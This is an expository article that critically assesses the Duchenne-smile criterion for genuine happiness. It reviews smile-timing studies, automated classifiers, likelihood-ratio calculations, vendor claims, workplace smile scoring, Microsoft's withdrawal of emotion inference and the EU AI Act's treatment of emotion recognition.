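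Frank and colleagues (1993) found that watching the eyes helped and watching the movement did not, while Ruan and colleagues (2020) found the reverse. The two experiments defined the correct answer differently, the first as the smile with AU6 and the second as the smile prompted by a funny video. Ruan and colleagues also describe a study in which Chinese speakers judged whether Duchenne and non-Duchenne smiles were real or fake. Those who considered the eyes most useful were right 71 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for those who preferred the mouth.

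### Length and smoothness

Researchers divide a smile into three phases: the onset, when the lip corners rise; the apex, when they stay near their highest point; and the offset, when they fall. Ekman and Friesen's markers of a felt smile include smooth movement through these phases and a total length of half a second to four seconds.

Frank and colleagues tested both markers by timing pairs of smiles selected from 44 women, with AU6 present in one smile of each pair and absent in the other. Half of the women had been alone and half had been describing their feelings to an interviewer. The table gives the average length in seconds and, in brackets, the variance, which measures how widely the lengths were spread.

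| Situation | Smiles with AU6 | Smiles without AU6 |
|---|---|---|
| With an interviewer | 3.32 (2.0) | 4.14 (7.6) |
| Alone | 6.18 (34.7) | 10.04 (165.5) |
| Both | 4.75 (20.0) | 7.09 (93.4) |

The average lengths did not differ significantly, but the lengths of smiles with AU6 varied much less, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 seconds compared with 9.7 for smiles without it. The pattern held in both situations, although Ekman's group had made the two sets of recordings 15 years apart. Frank timed the smiles himself and knew the hypothesis, but a second scorer who did not know it timed a third of them and agreed closely (a correlation of 0.86).

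The smiles with AU6 were also smoother, which the researchers defined as having phases that lengthen together. A longer smile with AU6 had a longer onset, apex and offset. In smiles without AU6, only the apex was related to the total length, so a long smile was one the woman had held at its peak for a long time.

These results are of little use for judging a single smile, because a four-second smile is not unusual in either group. Frank and colleagues found that smiles with AU6 move more regularly than smiles without it, which supports Ekman and Friesen's account. But nobody had asked the women to pose, so the results don't show how posed smiles move.

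*The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* compared posed and spontaneous smiles, using OpenFace to track the lip corners of 297 people in UvA-NEMO. The table gives the average length of each smile phase in seconds.

| Phase | Spontaneous | Posed |
|---|---|---|
| Onset | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| Apex | 2.97 | 1.84 |
| Offset | 1.10 | 0.68 |
| Whole smile | 5.00 | 3.09 |
| Standard deviation of the whole smile | 1.98 | 0.82 |

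The spontaneous smiles lasted longer than the posed ones in every phase, and their lengths varied more. In the 1993 study, the supposedly genuine smiles varied less. Both findings can be correct because the 1993 study sorted smiles by AU6, while this one sorted them by whether someone had asked for them. People who are asked to smile probably do so for about as long as seems normal, while the length of an amused person's smile depends on how long the amusement lasts.

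Ekman and Friesen's range performs badly on these smiles. If the lengths follow a bell curve, about 87 per cent of the posed smiles but only about 31 per cent of the spontaneous ones lasted less than four seconds. The opposite rule, which treats anything longer than four seconds as spontaneous, would be right about 78 per cent of the time, as often as the students who had learned to watch the mouth. The 78 per cent figure is probably a little high, because the study averaged each person's clips, which hides some variation. Ekman and Friesen had derived their range from conversations, where people have less time to smile.

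Whether posed or spontaneous smiles are smoother depends on how researchers define smoothness. Among the UvA-NEMO smiles, the posed ones look slightly rougher when measured by separate peaks per second (0.86 against 0.78), but the spontaneous ones look rougher when measured by how much the lip corners moved about at the apex. The spontaneous smiles also ended with the lip corners a little higher than they started.

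### Speed and symmetry

The most consistent difference is that posed smiles start faster than spontaneous ones. In *Movement Differences Between Deliberate and Spontaneous Facial Expressions*, Schmidt, Ambadar and colleagues (2006) studied 64 women who were asked to pose joy and other emotions, and who also smiled spontaneously during the session. Software tracked the lip corners in one smile of each kind from every woman.

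Both kinds of smile took a little over half a second to rise, but in the posed smiles the lip corners travelled twice as far and reached a top speed 2.5 times as high. Larger movements are usually faster, so Schmidt and colleagues repeated the analysis with size held constant. The posed smiles still rose faster, but the difference in how fast they fell disappeared.

In UvA-NEMO, by contrast, the posed smiles were faster because they covered about the same distance as the spontaneous ones in less time. The spontaneous smiles were responses to comedy, and so were probably broader than the passing smiles that Schmidt and colleagues recorded. *Comparison of deliberate and spontaneous facial movement in smiles and eyebrow raises* (Schmidt, Bhattacharya and Denlinger, 2009) again found faster onsets in posed smiles, in recordings of interviews. *The portrait of Dorian Gray* (2025) found in two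 experiments that the mouth widened faster and further in posed smiles. It also found that the eyebrows moved further apart when people posed, and suggested that people may have some deliberate control of the upper face, which could explain why AU6 is such an unreliable sign.

Schmidt and colleagues cite experiments with computer-generated faces in which a faster onset made a smile look less genuine to viewers. In this case the viewers' impression matches the measurements, which show that posed smiles usually do start faster.

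The evidence on symmetry, another of Ekman and Friesen's markers, is contradictory. In an early study, Ekman, Hager and Friesen found that 96 per cent of smiles at an amusing film were symmetrical. Schmidt and colleagues found no difference between posed and spontaneous smiles in the size, speed or duration of movement on the two sides. In *The Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Facial Movements Reveals the Left Side of a Posed Smile* (2023), the left corner of the mouth moved faster and further when people posed a smile.

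In the UvA-NEMO measurements, by contrast, posed smiles were more symmetrical than spontaneous ones on two measures, although the article's discussion describes them as less symmetrical. The movements of the two lip corners correlated at 0.96 in posed smiles and 0.92 in spontaneous ones, and the corners started to rise about 45 milliseconds apart in posed smiles and 76 milliseconds apart in spontaneous ones. A human coder could hardly see differences this small. Part of the disagreement may also come from what researchers measure. Schmidt and colleagues point out that symmetrical movement at the lip corners doesn't guarantee that the whole face looks symmetrical.

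### How a program sorts a smile

Dibeklioğlu, Salah and Gevers published UvA-NEMO in 2012 together with a program that used these clues. The database contains 1,240 videos of 400 people aged 8 to 76, of which 597 show spontaneous smiles and 643 posed ones. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* describes how the program works:

1. It follows points on the eyes, cheeks and mouth through the video.
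2. For every frame, it calculates how far the lip corners have moved from the middle of the mouth in the first frame. It divides this by the length of the mouth, so that it can compare large and small faces.
3. It treats the longest unbroken rise as the onset, the longest unbroken fall as the offset and everything between them as the apex.
4. It calculates 25 features of the movement, such as the length of each phase, the maximum speed, the acceleration and the difference between left and right.
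5. A classifier, which has learned from labelled clips how the features differ between the two kinds of smile, decides whether the smile is spontaneous or posed.

A smile that rises in 0.4 seconds, holds for 1.5 and falls in 0.5 would resemble the posed clips in nearly every feature that depends on time. The program does not need to determine whether the person raised their cheeks (AU6), although its eye and cheek measurements could reflect that movement.

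The third step can go wrong if an amused person's smile falters briefly on the way up, because the longest unbroken rise then covers only part of the onset. *The Dynamic Features of Lip Corners in Genuine and Posed Smiles* therefore used a different rule, counting the apex as everything between the first and last peaks that reach 70 per cent of the maximum.

Later programs learned the features from the data. One type uses restricted Boltzmann machines, which are neural networks with two layers. One layer receives measurements of the face, and the other learns which measurements tend to change together. The network may find useful patterns that no researcher thought of, but it is harder to tell which clues it relies on.

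A program could also apply the criterion almost directly by comparing the strengths of AU6 and AU12. *Differences in Facial Expressions between Spontaneous and Posed Smiles* (2020) measured the strength of each movement automatically and found stronger AU6 in spontaneous smiles and stronger AU12 in posed ones, which supports the criterion. But this result conflicts with Krumhuber and Manstead's Cardiff experiment, where AU6 was at least as common in posed smiles as in spontaneous ones, so the comparison might not work on other people.

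### How accurate the programs are

Programs score higher than people. In the table, the results for people come from Ruan and colleagues, and the results for software come from *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles*. SPOS is another database of spontaneous and posed expressions.

| Method | Smiles | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People told to watch the mouth | UvA-NEMO | 78% |
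| Lip and eye movements | UvA-NEMO | Up to 92.9% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machines | UvA-NEMO | Up to 97.3% |
| Restricted Boltzmann machines | SPOS | 86.3% |
| Wearable electrodes, strength and location of activity | Laboratory recordings | About 74% |
| Wearable electrodes, with timing added | Laboratory recordings | About 90% |
| Electrodes, smiles posed to hide a slightly unpleasant experience | Laboratory recordings | 94% |

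The accuracy of restricted Boltzmann machines varied with the recordings, from about 3 errors per 100 smiles on UvA-NEMO to about 14 on SPOS. Neither figure measures how well a program trained on one database works on another. AU detectors often do worse in that situation, and a program that relies on a smile's length and speed should too, since these depend on what made people smile.

It also matters whether the program was trained on the person it is judging. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* describes an experiment with a separate model for each person. Models using the strength and location of activity were 88 per cent accurate with a camera and 99 per cent accurate with electrodes. Such a model can learn, for example, that one woman's posed smiles are always broader on the left. It can't do this for a stranger, so we can infer little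 from these scores about how the software would perform on a customer or a traveller.

The experiment behind the 94 per cent result addressed a weakness in earlier ones. When researchers tell someone to smile, the length of the instruction may determine the length of the smile, and a program may then learn to detect the effect of the instruction rather than whether the smile is posed. In this experiment, people tried to look as though they were enjoying themselves during a slightly negative experience, and the instructions did not fix the timing of their smiles. The size and speed of the smiles still distinguished spontaneous smiles from posed ones, whatever the person's ethnicity. In a second experiment, ordinary viewers were poor at telling the two kinds apart.

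Trained coders also had difficulty, agreeing fairly well on which movements they saw but less well on whether the smile was posed or spontaneous. A developer would therefore get more reliable labels by recording how each smile came about than by collecting only the coders' opinions.

General-purpose AI models that accept video can also be asked whether a smile is genuine. They are trained partly on popular writing, much of which presents crow's feet as the test, so their answers may depend as much on the criterion's reputation as on how the face moves.

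### What the labels mean

The spontaneous smiles in UvA-NEMO come from people watching about five minutes of funny videos. For the posed smiles, the researchers showed people a sample smile and asked them to pose an enjoyment smile as realistically as they could. A program that scores 97 per cent on this dataset has learned to distinguish smiles made while watching comedy from smiles made on that instruction.

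Most smiles in daily life are neither made on instruction nor prompted by watching a comedy. A woman who smiles at a neighbour on the stairs may do so briefly and quickly, as in the posed clips, although she is pleased to see him. Spontaneous smiles aren't always happy. Schmidt and colleagues thought that some of the women in their study smiled because the task amused them, while others were embarrassed at failing to make a difficult face or were being polite to the experimenter.

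Suppose, as an invented example, that a program correctly labels 90 per cent of clips as spontaneous or posed, and that the two kinds are equally common. Some people don't find the videos funny, so only 80 per cent of the spontaneous smilers feel happy. Posing makes some people laugh, so 30 per cent of the posed smilers feel happy too. If the program's errors are unrelated to feeling, treating "spontaneous" as "happy" and "posed" as "not happy" will be right for only 70 per cent of people. Even a program that labelled every clip correctly would reach only 75 per cent.

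Posed smiles probably also vary with how people prepare them. *Distinct temporal features of genuine and deliberate facial expressions of surprise* describes experiments in which people faked surprise without preparation, by copying a genuine expression, or just after a jack-in-the-box had surprised them. Viewers responded differently to the improvised and the rehearsed versions. If the same is true of smiles, a program trained on people who copied a sample video may fail to recognize a smile as posed when someone prepared for it by remembering a good joke.

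Training on posed faces can also make software look better than it is. *Emotions Are Perceived Differently From Posed and Spontaneous Facial Expressions* (2025) reports three studies, with 470, 438 and 1,500 participants, in which viewers recognised emotions much better from posed faces than from spontaneous ones. Software tested on posed faces probably has an easier task too.

*Blocking Mimicry Makes True and False Smiles Look the Same* used stricter labels, counting a smile as true only if it was a reaction to something amusing and the person reported strong positive feelings. False smiles came from people who were asked to look amused and reported little or no positive feeling. These labels are much closer to what the criterion is meant to detect. But all six true smiles included AU6, and none of the six false ones did. The true smiles also lasted a second longer on average and were more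 symmetrical. A viewer or program could get every answer right using any one of these clues, so success on such clips can't show which clue matters.

### Clues that come from the recording

A classifier can also learn from differences in how researchers made the two sets of recordings:

- Instructions about the face: Schmidt and colleagues' participants had to return to a neutral expression after each pose. This may explain why their posed smiles fell further than their spontaneous ones, which could fade gradually.
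- The length of the video: spontaneous smiles in UvA-NEMO last longer, so a program could do fairly well from the number of frames without analysing the face.
- What came before: a person who has been laughing for several minutes may not have a fully neutral face when the next smile begins.
- Eye direction: someone watching a film looks at the screen, while someone posing may look at the camera.
- The person's identity: 43 people in UvA-NEMO have no spontaneous smiles and 32 have no posed ones. If their clips appear in both the training and the test data, a program could recognise the person and guess the label.

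Researchers can check for most of these. They can cut every clip to the same length, keep each person's clips entirely in either the training or the test data, and test the program on a database it has never processed. To find out whether the program detects happiness, they would also need to ask people how they felt during each smile, then see whether it separates happy from unhappy people among those who smiled without being asked.

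## Calculating what the combination says about feeling

An observer can calculate how strongly a Duchenne smile indicates happiness by comparing how often happy and unhappy people raise their cheeks when they smile. Published estimates of these two rates differ so widely that the same smile could be good evidence of happiness, no evidence or slight evidence against it.

### From happy people to happy smiles

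The calculation uses four quantities:

- **Sensitivity** is the share of happy smiles that include AU6.
- **Specificity** is the share of other smiles that lack AU6.
- **The likelihood ratio** is how many times more common AU6 is in happy smiles than in other smiles, or sensitivity / (1 − specificity).
- **The base rate** is the share of all smiles in a situation that are happy, before anyone looks at the cheeks.

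The claim that happy people make Duchenne smiles concerns only sensitivity. The probability that someone making a Duchenne smile is happy also depends on specificity and the base rate. Suppose staff at a complaints desk see 1,000 smiles in a month, of which 50 are happy. If AU6 appears in 90 per cent of the happy smiles and 30 per cent of the rest, the staff will see 45 happy Duchenne smiles and 285 that are not happy, so about six in seven Duchenne smiles will not be happy.

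The same sum is quicker with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds of happiness after seeing AU6 = odds before × likelihood ratio

A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds of happiness unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them. A sign with low sensitivity can still be informative. If 22 per cent of happy people and 2 per cent of other people made a certain expression, the likelihood ratio would be 11. The expression would be strong evidence of happiness when it appeared, but its absence would mean very little. This is why Barrett and colleagues assess reliability, which corresponds to sensitivity, separately from specificity.

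### Likelihood ratios from recorded smiles

The most favourable figures for the criterion come from the 80 clips that Ruan and colleagues showed to students. Their FACS coders found AU6 in 37 of the 40 spontaneous smiles and 7 of the 40 posed ones:

likelihood ratio = (37/40) / (7/40) = 0.925 / 0.175 ≈ 5.3

Suppose that 70 per cent of the smiles at a party are happy. The odds that a smile is happy are 70 to 30, or 2.33, and AU6 raises them to 12.4, a chance of about 93 per cent. If only 20 per cent of the smiles in a tense meeting are happy, AU6 raises the odds from 0.25 to 1.3, a chance of about 57 per cent. AU6 is equally strong evidence in both places, but at the meeting a smile that includes it is only slightly more likely than not to be happy.

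With so few clips, the true ratio could plausibly lie anywhere from 2.7 to 10. The estimate of 5.3 may also be too high for general use, because 17.5 per cent is an unusually low share of Duchenne smiles among posed smiles. Ruan and colleagues list earlier studies that found 56, 60, 67 and 71 per cent, as well as the 83 per cent that Krumhuber and Manstead found. One reason for the difference may be that Ruan and colleagues' coders counted a trace of AU6 as absent. If posed smiles included AU6 as often as in those studies, the ratio would fall to between 1.1 and 1.7, even with the same 92.5 per cent for spontaneous smiles. Ruan and colleagues also had no reports of what each person felt.

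Riediger, Studtmann and colleagues (2014), in *No smile like another*, chose their smile clips more carefully. They were testing how well younger and older adults can tell what a smiling person feels, so they needed to verify what each person felt while smiling. For the amused smiles, they filmed people watching funny videos and cartoons, and kept a smile only if the person rated their amusement at 60 or more out of 100 and reported no other feeling. The angry smiles came from an earlier experiment in which a computer task was set up to fail and the experimenter rudely blamed the participant. They kept these smiles only if they followed an insulting remark and the person reported more anger or negative feeling than before.

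Among younger adults, AU6 appeared in 57.1 per cent of both the amused and the angry smiles, or 8 of the 14 codable clips in each group. The likelihood ratio is exactly 1, so raised cheeks did not help distinguish amusement from anger. With only 14 clips per group, the data would also fit a true ratio anywhere from 0.5 to 1.9. The angry people were only mildly angry, with scores averaging less than a third of the maximum. Some may also have been amused by the accusation, but nobody asked them.

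Riediger and colleagues also asked people to pose polite smiles, for example at a friend's unfunny joke. Younger adults raised their cheeks in 36 per cent of these smiles. Adults in their seventies did so in 93 per cent, more often than when they were amused (71 per cent). Permanent lines around the eyes may have misled the coders, who agreed less about older faces (a kappa of 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about younger ones (0.95).

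The table applies the two base rates to these results and to two from earlier studies. Spice gives the rates for Girard and colleagues' 751 smiles.

| Smiles compared | AU6 in happy smiles | AU6 in other smiles | Likelihood ratio | Chance of happiness, from 70% | Chance of happiness, from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues: spontaneous and posed | 92.5% | 17.5% | 5.3 | 93% | 57% |
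| Riediger and colleagues: amused and posed, younger adults | 57% | 36% | 1.6 | 79% | 29% |
| Girard and colleagues: positive emotion and none | 90% | 80% | 1.1 | 72% | 22% |
| Riediger and colleagues: amused and angry, younger adults | 57% | 57% | 1.0 | 70% | 20% |
| Krumhuber and Manstead: amused and posed for a prize | 70% | 83% | 0.8 | 66% | 17% |
| Riediger and colleagues: amused and posed, older adults | 71% | 93% | 0.8 | 64% | 16% |

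Only one of the six comparisons gives a ratio above 2. The studies differed in coding standards and smile strength, so averaging the ratios would not be meaningful.

In Ekman and colleagues' 1990 film experiment, one of the foundations of the criterion, the odds that a smile was a Duchenne smile were about 4.1 times as high during pleasant films as during unpleasant ones. This figure is an odds ratio, which is close to the likelihood ratio only when AU6 is very rare in unhappy smiles. An odds ratio of 4.1 would mean a likelihood ratio of 3.1 if 10 per cent of the smiles at unpleasant films included AU6, but only 1.3 if 70 per cent did. Girard and colleagues' rates of 90 and 80 per cent give an odds ratio of 2.25 but a likelihood ratio of 1.1.

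The odds ratio also takes account of smiles without AU6, which the likelihood ratio leaves out. In Girard and colleagues' data, 10 per cent of happy smiles lacked AU6, against 20 per cent of other smiles, so its absence halves the odds of happiness and is more informative than its presence. But if 70 per cent of smiles are happy, a smile without AU6 still has a 54 per cent chance of being happy, so calling it false would be wrong more often than right.

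The criterion can also be less accurate than a guess that ignores the face. If 70 per cent of smiles are happy, assuming that every smile is happy gives 70 per cent accuracy, while applying the criterion gives 69 per cent with Girard and colleagues' rates. If 20 per cent are happy, assuming that none are gives 80 per cent accuracy and the criterion gives 34 per cent. In everyday life the share of smiles that are happy is probably high, since *Duchenne Smiles as Honest Signals of Chronic Positive Mood* notes that most people report a better than neutral mood. Someone who trusts smiles with raised cheeks may therefore be right most of the time because most smiles are happy, and wrongly think the raised cheeks are the reason.

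### Adding an imperfect detector

These calculations assume that the observer knows whether AU6 occurred. Software makes mistakes, so the ratio based on its output will usually be closer to 1. To illustrate this, we can combine Ruan and colleagues' rates with a hypothetical detector that finds 80 per cent of real AU6 and falsely reports it in 15 per cent of smiles without it. These error rates are invented, but they are not unusual for current software on familiar kinds of video.

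The detector reports AU6 in happy smiles when it finds a real one or raises a false alarm:

0.925 × 0.80 + 0.075 × 0.15 = 0.751

For the other smiles the sum is:

0.175 × 0.80 + 0.825 × 0.15 = 0.264

The likelihood ratio falls from 5.3 to 0.751 / 0.264 ≈ 2.8. At the meeting where 20 per cent of smiles are happy, a smile reported to include AU6 now has a 42 per cent chance of being happy, which is less than even.

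Nearly half of the detector's reports in the unhappy smiles are false alarms. Reducing them would therefore help more than finding the AU6 that the detector misses:

| Detector | Likelihood ratio | Chance of happiness, from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | 5.3 | 57% |
| Finds 80%, 15% false alarms | 2.8 | 42% |
| Finds 100%, 15% false alarms | 3.1 | 44% |
| Finds 80%, 5% false alarms | 4.1 | 51% |
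| Finds 80%, 55% false alarms | 1.3 | 25% |

The detector also limits the ratio. Even if every happy smile included AU6 and no other smile did, the ratio with this software would be only 0.80 / 0.15, or 5.3.

The last row shows what can happen when errors cluster in strong smiles. If a fifth of the smiles without AU6 are strong, a false alarm rate of 15 per cent could be an average of 5 per cent in weak smiles and 55 per cent in strong ones. The 55 per cent rate applies to a receptionist who greets everyone with a broad smile, so a report of AU6 raises the chance of happiness only from 20 to 25 per cent. People who want to look happy have good reason to smile broadly, so the detector would be least reliable for the people the criterion is meant to catch, and this would not be visible in its published average.

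When happy people smile more broadly than unhappy ones, the clustering of false alarms on broad smiles makes the software look accurate, because most of them fall on happy people. This apparent accuracy would disappear wherever unhappy people had a reason to smile broadly.

### Comparing a person with themselves

Some people raise their cheeks in nearly every smile and others rarely do. Defenders of basic emotions can attribute some of this variation to anatomy, and *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states* lists differences in facial muscle structure among the explanations they give. A cheek raise is almost no evidence of happiness in someone who does it in nine of every ten smiles, but it may well be evidence in someone who does it in only one of ten.

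Comparing people with themselves removes such habits, but the groups may still not differ. *Automated Dyadic Data Recorder (ADDR) Framework and Analysis of Facial Cues* (2017) used OpenFace to measure how often witnesses smiled while answering an interrogator's questions, either truthfully or by bluffing. Bluffers showed AU6 slightly more often (0.273 against 0.247), but the difference was not statistically significant. Subtracting each witness's smiling during baseline questions gave the two groups almost identical AU12 values (−0.165 and −0.162, p = 0.93). Both are negative because witnesses smiled less during the relevant questions than during the baseline ones. The study concerned lying, not happiness, so it is only indirect evidence about the criterion.

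Subtracting a baseline taken from a single smile also adds the baseline's noise to the result. An observer therefore needs several earlier smiles from the same person, made in a known mood and in similar conditions. A friend has seen such smiles, but a stranger or a camera at a shop door usually hasn't.

### Averaging over many smiles

A weak sign can become useful when an observer sees many smiles. If the combination appears in 90 per cent of smiles in a happy group and 80 per cent in an unhappy one, an observer who sees one smile can identify the group correctly about 55 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing. With 25 smiles from the same group, this rises to about 76 per cent, and with 100 to about 92 per cent.

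Combining evidence from many smiles works only if the smiles are independent of one another. Smiles from 100 people come close to this, because one person's habit of raising their cheeks balances another's habit of keeping them still, but 100 smiles from one person all reflect the same habit. More recordings of that person will make the observer more confident without making the verdict more accurate. A detector that mistakes a man's high cheekbones for AU6 will also repeat the mistake in every clip.

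The same problem affects Corcoran's suggestion that a Duchenne smile may mean that a person often feels positive. If so, the share of a person's smiles over a month that are Duchenne smiles should be a better guide to their usual mood than any single smile. But that share also reflects their facial habits, and a researcher would have to separate habit from mood, for example by testing whether the share rises and falls with the same person's mood.

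### Adding context

Knowing the situation changes the base rate, often by more than any facial movement could. To raise the chance of happiness from 20 to 70 per cent, a sign would need a likelihood ratio of 9.3, well above the best estimate for AU6. Louis-Philippe Morency, one of Girard's co-authors, told Spice that researchers need to take context into account, and the article notes that someone might behave the same way at a wedding and at a funeral. Knowing which event it is gives an observer most of the available information.

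The likelihood ratio can also change with context. AU6 distinguished comedy from posing in Ruan and colleagues' clips but not comedy from anger in Riediger and colleagues' clips, so a company that measured the ratio in one setting couldn't assume it held in another.

Adding more facial signs helps less than multiplying their ratios would suggest. Two independent signs, each with a ratio of 2, have a combined ratio of 4. But when strong smiles usually include raised cheeks, as in Girard and colleagues' recordings, smile strength and raised cheeks mostly provide the same information, and their combined ratio will be much closer to 2. A program that multiplied the ratios would produce an overconfident estimate. Voice, words and what has just happened are better additions because they depend less on the strength of the smile.

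### Is self-report good enough?

Each of these ratios depends on the labels "happy" and "not happy". The person who smiled is the most direct source for these labels, but may misremember the feeling, give the answer they think the researcher wants, or use the scale differently from other people. The timing of the rating also matters. Girard and colleagues had one rating for each task, so a laugh at the punchline and a polite smile afterwards received the same score. Riediger and colleagues asked about amusement after each funny item, which ties the answer more closely to the smile, but they measured anger only before and after the whole accusation.

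Defenders of the criterion can fairly argue that such errors make a real connection look weaker than it is. If the true rates of AU6 were 92.5 and 17.5 per cent, and a fifth of the labels in each group were wrong, researchers would observe 77.5 and 32.5 per cent. The likelihood ratio would appear to be 2.4 instead of 5.3.

The same reasoning limits how much errors in self-reports can explain. In Girard and colleagues' data, the observed rates are 90 per cent for happy smiles and 80 per cent for unhappy ones. If wrong labels were equally common in both groups, they would bring the two rates closer together without changing their sum of 170 per cent. Since no rate can exceed 100 per cent, the true rate for unhappy smiles would be at least 70 per cent, and the true likelihood ratio would be at most 100 / 70, or about 1.4. Even that ratio would require a third of the labels to be wrong. Poor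 self-reports might therefore have made a weak sign look slightly weaker, but they could not have made a strong sign look weak in this sample.

No other standard clearly improves on self-report. Brain activity and heart rate don't depend on what people are willing to admit, but researchers can learn which patterns go with happiness only by asking people how they feel, so errors in those reports also affect these measures. Observers' ratings show only how a smile looks. Using AU6 to choose the genuine smiles is circular, as Ruan and colleagues also point out.

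Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025), in *Faking It Isn't Making It*, argue that researchers have confused three questions: how people produce expressions, how accurately others infer feelings from them, and how others respond to an expression's appearance, whatever the person feels. Researchers can answer only the last without measuring feeling. A test of the genuine-smile criterion has to establish whether the person smiling is happy, whereas a study of whether customers like a smiling assistant does not.

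The most practical improvement is to require two kinds of evidence to agree, as Riediger and colleagues did when they kept only the amused smiles of people who had watched something funny and also reported strong amusement. This removes many doubtful labels, but also mild and mixed feelings, which are probably common in ordinary life, so a likelihood ratio from such clips should overstate how well the criterion works. Researchers could keep the harder cases by having people watch their own recordings soon afterwards and rate each smile separately, though people might then judge their feelings from their faces.

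### Group averages and individual verdicts

The numbers are better suited to comparing groups in a fixed task than to judging individuals. A film studio might show two versions of a scene to separate audiences, in the same room with the same cameras and software. If one version pleased 70 per cent of viewers and the other 50 per cent, then at Ruan and colleagues' rates, 70 per cent of the smiles at the first version would include AU6, against 55 per cent at the second. The studio would need about 160 smiles from each audience to have a good chance of detecting this difference. Detector errors would matter less than usual because they would affect both audiences in much the same way.

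With Girard and colleagues' rates, the gap would shrink to 87 versus 85 per cent, and the studio would need about 4,700 smiles from each audience to detect it. Asking a few hundred viewers whether they enjoyed the scene would give a clearer answer. Measuring AU6 makes more sense when people can't report their feelings or when asking would interrupt them.

These calculations would not let the studio decide whether the woman in the third row had enjoyed herself. Before anyone looked at her, the chance that she had would be 70 per cent. If she raised her cheeks, it would rise to 93 per cent using the first set of rates, or 72 per cent using the second.

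## Use in products and treatment in law

Several companies sell software that infers happiness from AU6 and AU12. It may report how strong each movement is, how happy the person looks, or whether the happiness is genuine. Detecting the movements accurately is not enough to justify a score for happiness or genuineness.

### What vendors claim

In Noldus' *Smile like you mean it* (2018), a blog post promoting the company's FaceReader program, Jason Rogers describes a small test in which he sent volunteers an online video of comic accidents and had FaceReader score their faces. He then sorted the recordings into neutral, real and false smiles by his own judgement, without seeing the program's scores. The smiles he called real had more AU6 and AU7, and those he called false had more AU14, the dimpler, which he treats as the sign of a lopsided smile.

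The test only weakly supports the program. Rogers had learned that felt smiles involve the eyes, so he may have sorted the smiles that way, and FaceReader may have detected the same feature. He doesn't report how many people took part or whether he asked them if they were amused. AU14 is also a different movement from the uneven pull on the lip corners that Ekman and Friesen had in mind.

FaceReader classified one man as happy in two photographs, although Rogers considered only one of the smiles real. The program's happiness score therefore did not measure whether the smile was genuine, and a customer would have to check the separate scores for the eyes. Rogers recommends this check to companies that suspect a respondent of praising a product out of politeness, but even the most favourable published rates for AU6 are a weak basis for judging one person.

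Rogers adds that he spent years practising in front of a mirror because he couldn't smile convincingly in photographs. He concludes that he has to be happy to look happy, but the practice may also have taught him to control the muscle.

iMotions, which sells software for combining facial analysis with other measurements, makes a stronger claim. iMotions' *The Many Faces of Emotion* describes AU6 with AU12 as "the true marker of happiness" and lists the detection of spontaneous and posed emotion among the uses of its tools. It equates spontaneous emotion with the Duchenne smile and posed emotion with the "Pan-Am" smile, a mouth-only smile named after the airline whose cabin crew had to smile at passengers. But the students who posed amusement for a prize made mostly Duchenne smiles, so this rule would have classed most of their performances as spontaneous.

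The same article also lists AU6 and AU12 for embarrassed smiles and for coy smiles, which it associates with shyness and flirtation. By iMotions' definitions, a coy smile differs from a "genuine" one only in a tilted head or averted gaze, so software that measured just the two movements could not tell them apart. Neither company's article gives an error rate for separating felt smiles from others.

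### Scoring applicants and staff

HireVue, an American company that runs recorded job interviews for employers, used to score applicants partly on their facial movements. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, complained to the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019, and in January 2021 HireVue announced that it had dropped facial analysis. It said that, for most jobs, facial movements were far less closely related to performance than other parts of the assessment. A program could detect every movement correctly and still be poor at predicting job performance, so this doesn't show that the software misread people's faces.

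Other employers have demanded smiles from their staff. In 2009 the Japanese railway company Keihin Electric Express introduced a program that scored employees' smiles from 0 to 100. A Chinese subsidiary of Canon later installed office cameras that let employees in only if they smiled. An unhappy employee can satisfy such a system, since nearly everyone can pull up their lip corners on request and many people can raise their cheeks too.

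Requiring a smile also removes any information it gave about happiness. If everyone must smile to open a door, happy and unhappy employees smile there equally often, and the likelihood ratio is 1. If the employer wants a pleasant atmosphere rather than a measurement of mood, the criterion is irrelevant, and the objection is that employees have to show a feeling they may not have.

Johnson (2026) reports in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the American health provider Kaiser Permanente, has struggled with technology that scores her empathy, because her voice is hoarse. A smile detector could similarly misjudge someone whose cheeks hardly move.

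### Microsoft's withdrawal

Microsoft stopped offering emotion inference to most customers of its Azure face-analysis service in 2022. In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, the company said that classifying emotions raised privacy questions, that researchers lacked consensus on what "emotions" are, and that the link between expression and feeling did not generalise across uses, regions and groups of people. New customers lost access on 21 June 2022, and existing customers had until 30 June 2023 to stop using it.

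Microsoft also withdrew the tools that reported whether a person was smiling, along with those that estimated age, gender, hair and makeup. This decision follows from its argument that customers could use such predictions to stereotype people, discriminate against them or unfairly deny them services. The scientific objections don't explain the decision, because detecting a smile doesn't require any theory of emotion.

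After the withdrawal, Microsoft still offered the positions of facial landmarks, from which a customer could work out whether the lip corners had risen. It also kept the withdrawn features for some accessibility tools, such as Seeing AI, an app for blind people. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"*, a response by academic researchers, points out that the withdrawal covered only the Azure Face services. For other products, Microsoft promised to analyse emotion inference carefully, which the researchers considered a much weaker commitment.

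### When detecting a smile becomes emotion recognition

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, distinguishes detecting a smile from inferring happiness. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which includes data from facial expressions. Recital 18, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, lists happiness, amusement and embarrassment among the emotions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, the recital excludes merely detecting an obvious expression such as a smile or frown, unless the detection is used to identify or infer an emotion.

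The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, distinguish detecting a smile from inferring an emotion. Under the guidelines, a broadcaster that counts how often its newsreaders smile at the camera is not using emotion recognition. A system that concludes that a person is happy does perform emotion recognition, as does one that infers from the lack of a smile that an employee is unhappy with customers.

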